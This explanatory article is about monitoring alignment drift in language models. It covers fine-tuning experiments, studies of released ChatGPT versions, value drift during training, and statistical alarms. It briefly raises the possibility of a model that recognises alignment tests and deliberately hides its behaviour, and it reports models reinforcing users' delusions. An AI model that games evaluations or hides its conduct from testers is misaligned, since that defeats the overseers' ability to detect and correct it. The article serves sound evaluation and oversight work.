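The Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged when its reasoning was on, but was about 30 points less aligned when its reasoning was off. It also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

In a separate experiment, letting the model reason briefly before answering hid most of the change. Its drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. The model didn't appear to be covering up bad intentions, because its reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers that followed.

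The gap may exist because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. If so, it might be much smaller in a model whose training examples included reasoning. Kaplan suggests an experiment to test this but hasn't run it. Until someone does, testing a reasoning model both with and without reasoning makes sense, especially since companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money.

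Composite scores can hide drift. In an earlier trial, the model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by only 2.6 points on the composite of seven dimensions, well within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest, the fall was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks out a dimension because its change looked large, so an evaluator should retest a suspicious dimension with new questions before reporting the size of the change.

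### How far to trust the instrument

Kaplan's paper is a single-author preprint about two small models. He caused the drift himself rather than testing a developer's real updates. He tested three dimensions, in chat only, and most of the fine-tuned models came from a single training run. He also decided which answers counted as aligned. To check the classifier, he labelled 20 replies himself and had an AI assistant label 60.

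Kaplan says the classifier comes from a different family than either model he tested, but it is a Llama model, as is one of the two he tested. The overlap probably made little difference, since the same main changes in Llama appeared when a DeepSeek model scored the replies on a seven-point scale.

His argument that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores both versions holds only if those biases affect both versions equally. If a new model writes longer or more polished replies, and the judge scores such replies higher, the model's score will rise even if its conduct is the same. Testing one model twice can't reveal this, because both sets of replies have the same style. Kaplan's results contain a small example. The classifier sometimes gave a label to a reply that had misunderstood the question. With Qwen's reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice seemed to raise its alignment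 by 5 points when those replies were included. Without them, the gain was 2.5 points and no longer significant.

The questions were also rated 6 out of 7 by Kaplan's AI judges for how much they looked like a test. Answers to the most test-like questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, but this doesn't rule out a model that recognised all the questions as tests and deliberately hid its behaviour.

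None of this casts much doubt on the 30-point gap, which is several times larger than the noise. No one knows how often such gaps occur in large commercial models.

### Drift in released models

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. It also answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion survey questions in March, but only 22.1% in June.

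GPT-3.5 kept answering the survey, but 27% of its opinions changed between the March and June versions. Measuring how much of that change was real required running each version twice. The March version gave different answers in its two runs on 2.8% of questions, and the June version on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was real change.

The same study shows how a scoring rule can exaggerate drift. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. An alignment test that detects refusals by a fixed phrase could fail in the same way, because a model that began to refuse in different words would appear to be complying.

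*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores on language tasks and found that they changed in steps, between March and April and again between June and July, probably because of updates. These scores measure ability rather than values, but an update could change both. An evaluator should therefore test after every known update as well as at regular intervals.

Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and GPT-5 graded each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back, and bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. In August 2025, the model OpenAI offered developers as gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the model under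 the same name showed far more good behaviour than bad.

The August figures came from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, and the October figures from the researchers' own run, so a difference in procedure might have caused the reversal. However, GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, and a difference in procedure would probably have changed its score too. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 itself had changed. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

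Each reading of a model's behaviour should be dated and repeated, because the model can change the next day. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that this possibility makes attention to alignment benchmarks "practically for naught", since GPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed in two months. They also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through OpenAI's programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, so all the readings in a series should use the same one.

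*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five trust-related benchmarks. The average absolute change between neighbouring generations was well above the level expected without drift. This comparison is necessary because absolute changes can't cancel out, so noise alone raises their average. If the standard error of a difference is 3 points, an unchanged model will show an average absolute change of about 2.4 points. An absolute change also doesn't show whether a model got better or worse.

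A 2026 study by Naser, which Kaplan cites, traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. But *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles on six platforms. Both could be right, since a model may change a great deal between versions but very little within one.

### When values shift during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for when a model's values change during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They saved copies of four small models during training and asked the copies 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

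Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before this probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

The first stage, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, changed values quickly. When Llama-3-3B learned from real chatbot conversations, its probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When it learned from synthetic examples instead, that probability barely changed, but its probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

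In the next stage, a model learns which of two replies people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues say this rarely changes the values set in the first stage, because the two replies usually express similar values. However, in their own results, two of the three training methods they compared raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change, one by 0.27 and the other by 0.20. A developer should therefore measure values after each stage, and several times early in the first.

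### Keeping a series comparable

The test can change as well as the model being tested. Companies withdraw old judge models, questions leak, and server software changes. An anchor set is a group of questions or models that an evaluator keeps unchanged so that readings from different dates remain comparable.

Suppose an evaluator tests a commercial model in January and June, along with an open model whose files she has stored:

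| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| Stored model | 80 | 77 | −3 |

The stored model can't have changed, so the fall in its score must come from the test or from noise. Subtracting that fall from the commercial model's leaves a fall of 1 point. If each reading has an independent standard error of 1 point, the corrected change has a standard error of 2 points, compared with 1.4 for the uncorrected one. The correction also assumes that any problem with the test affected both models equally, so it helps to store more than one model.

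The anchor questions also need careful wording. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in many equivalent forms. Some models' answers depended heavily on whether an option was labelled "yes" or "no", or on which option came first. Others had little of this bias but still favoured the affirmative verdict, however it was labelled. A new version of a model may therefore have a different bias from the old one, and keeping the wording fixed won't remove that difference.

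Suppose an old model supports an action 80% of the time when asked whether it approves, but only 40% of the time when asked whether it objects. The new model supports it 60% of the time under either wording. The average is 60% for both models, but an evaluator who used only the first wording would report a 20-point fall. Including both wordings from the start avoids this mistake. Evaluators can also let models answer in free text and have a judge record the decision. In Huang's study, judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored.

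When the judge has to change, the evaluator can have the new judge rescore the old replies. Suppose the old judge gave January's replies 91 and June's 89, while the new judge gives them 87 and 88. The evaluator should then publish the whole series under the new judge and note that the direction of the change depends on the judge. Rescoring is possible only if someone kept the replies, which Kaplan recommends for this reason.

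If the auditor in an automated audit has changed too, the evaluator has to run the old model again with the new auditor, not just rescore.

If the questions change, the evaluator should run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Suppose one model scores 93 on the old test and 88 on the new one. The evaluator can add 5 points to every later score and continue the old series, but only if the gap is about the same for other models. Gaps of 4, 5 and 6 points for three models would support the adjustment, but gaps of 1, 5 and 12 would mean that the tests measure different things, and the evaluator should start a new series.

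Leaked questions can make a model look better than it is. An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and giving both sets to the current model and to an older one trained before the leak. If the older model scores 90 on both sets, but the current one scores 96 on the leaked questions and 89 on the new ones, the leak probably explains the current model's seven-point gap.

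Keeping most questions private and replacing some at each round limits the damage from models learning the test, as long as enough old questions remain to compare results between rounds. The replacements should be new questions rather than rewordings, because a model that has learned the right answer to one wording will probably recognise another. Recent events are a useful source of new questions. The blog post *In Search of Lost Time* proposes training a model on records up to some date, testing it on what happened afterwards, and then moving the date forward.

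### Alarms for slow drift

A model may get slightly worse over many weeks without any single reading looking unusual. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small shortfalls:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + baseline − x_t − k)

Here x_t is the reading in week t, and k is an allowance for shortfalls too small to matter. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good weeks can't offset a later decline.

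With a baseline of 95 and k = 1, four weekly readings give:

| Week | Reading | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 0 + 95 − 94 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 0 + 95 − 93 − 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 93 | 1 + 95 − 93 − 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 92 | 2 + 95 − 92 − 1 | 4 |

If the standard error is 2 points, the lowest reading is only 1.5 standard errors below the baseline, so testing each week separately would not detect a change. But an alarm that triggers when C reaches 4 would go off in week 4.

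A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. If readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 2 points, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about once every nine months and detects a lasting fall of 2 points after about four weeks on average. A threshold of 8 gives a false alarm about once every six years but takes about eight weeks to detect the same fall.

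These figures also assume the baseline is right. If the true level is 93 and a lucky first reading set the baseline at 95, C will rise by about 1 a week even though the model hasn't changed. The baseline should be the average of several readings, preferably from different days.

The formula detects only falls. A second sum that adds x_t − baseline − k would detect rises. These are also worth investigating, because a sudden improvement may mean that the questions have leaked.

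### False alarms across many dimensions

Monitoring many dimensions creates another problem. If an evaluator tests 20 dimensions every week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the expected number of false alarms is

20 × 0.05 = 1 per week

If 20 independent dimensions are each tested weekly with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm each week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People who receive alarms that often will soon stop investigating them.

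Testing each dimension at a significance level of 0.25% instead of 5% would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 weeks. But the minimum detectable change would rise from 2.8 to about 3.9 standard errors, and detecting changes as small as before would take nearly twice as many questions.

The evaluator could instead keep the 5% level and retest only the dimensions that fail. An unchanged dimension has a 5% chance of failing again, so this also leaves about one false alarm every 20 weeks, and it adds roughly one extra test a week. However, it misses more real changes. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a change, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time. The retest also needs new questions, and ideally another server and judge, or it may repeat the original error.

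For serious failures, missing a real change is worse than investigating a false alarm. A company might reasonably investigate every alarm about its agents deleting customers' files, but wait for a second alarm before looking into a change in tone.

### A monitoring protocol

Before the series starts, the evaluator should run the unchanged model several times, set the baseline and alarm thresholds, and write down the smallest change worth detecting on each dimension. If the test can't detect a change that small, it needs more questions.

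For every reading, the evaluator should record:

- the date, the model's exact version and the route used to reach it
- the system prompt, tools, sampling settings, and whether and how long the model could reason
- the versions of the questions, the judge and the judge's instructions
- every reply, including failures to answer
- the score on each dimension, with its standard error and minimum detectable change

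Evaluators should count failures to answer separately. In Kaplan's main experiment, the original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, while the version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions. An evaluator who dropped the unanswered questions would have missed an obvious sign that the model had changed.

A full test makes sense before release and after any new training, announced update, or change to the system prompt, tools or reasoning settings. Because providers can also change a model without announcing it, a smaller set of anchor questions should be asked every week, and the full test repeated perhaps every three months. A company that uses a model for high-stakes work may need to test more often. The reference values should be measured again on a separate schedule, since people's values can change while the model stays the same.

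The evaluator should also decide in advance what will trigger an investigation and where it will start:

| Trigger | Where to start |
|---|---|
| A cumulative-sum alarm, or a dimension that fails twice | Retest with new questions, with reasoning on and off |
| A stored model's score moves | Check the judge, server and software |
| A sudden improvement | Look for leaked questions or a change in scoring |
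| Many more unanswered questions | Check token limits and reply formats, then look for an unannounced update |
| One grave failure in real use | Read the full record, whatever the average score |

If the change remains after these checks, someone should read a sample of the old and new replies side by side. A lower honesty score could come from more lies or from more hedging, and a developer would respond differently to each.

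When nothing triggers an investigation, the evaluator should still report how large a change could have gone unnoticed. Kaplan reports the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90% interval for the change. The range was ±2.9 points for Qwen with reasoning on after training on 75% harmful advice, although this excludes differences between servers. It was ±8.6 points for Llama after training on correct advice. Kaplan detected no drift in either case, but the test could have missed an 8-point drop in Llama's alignment.
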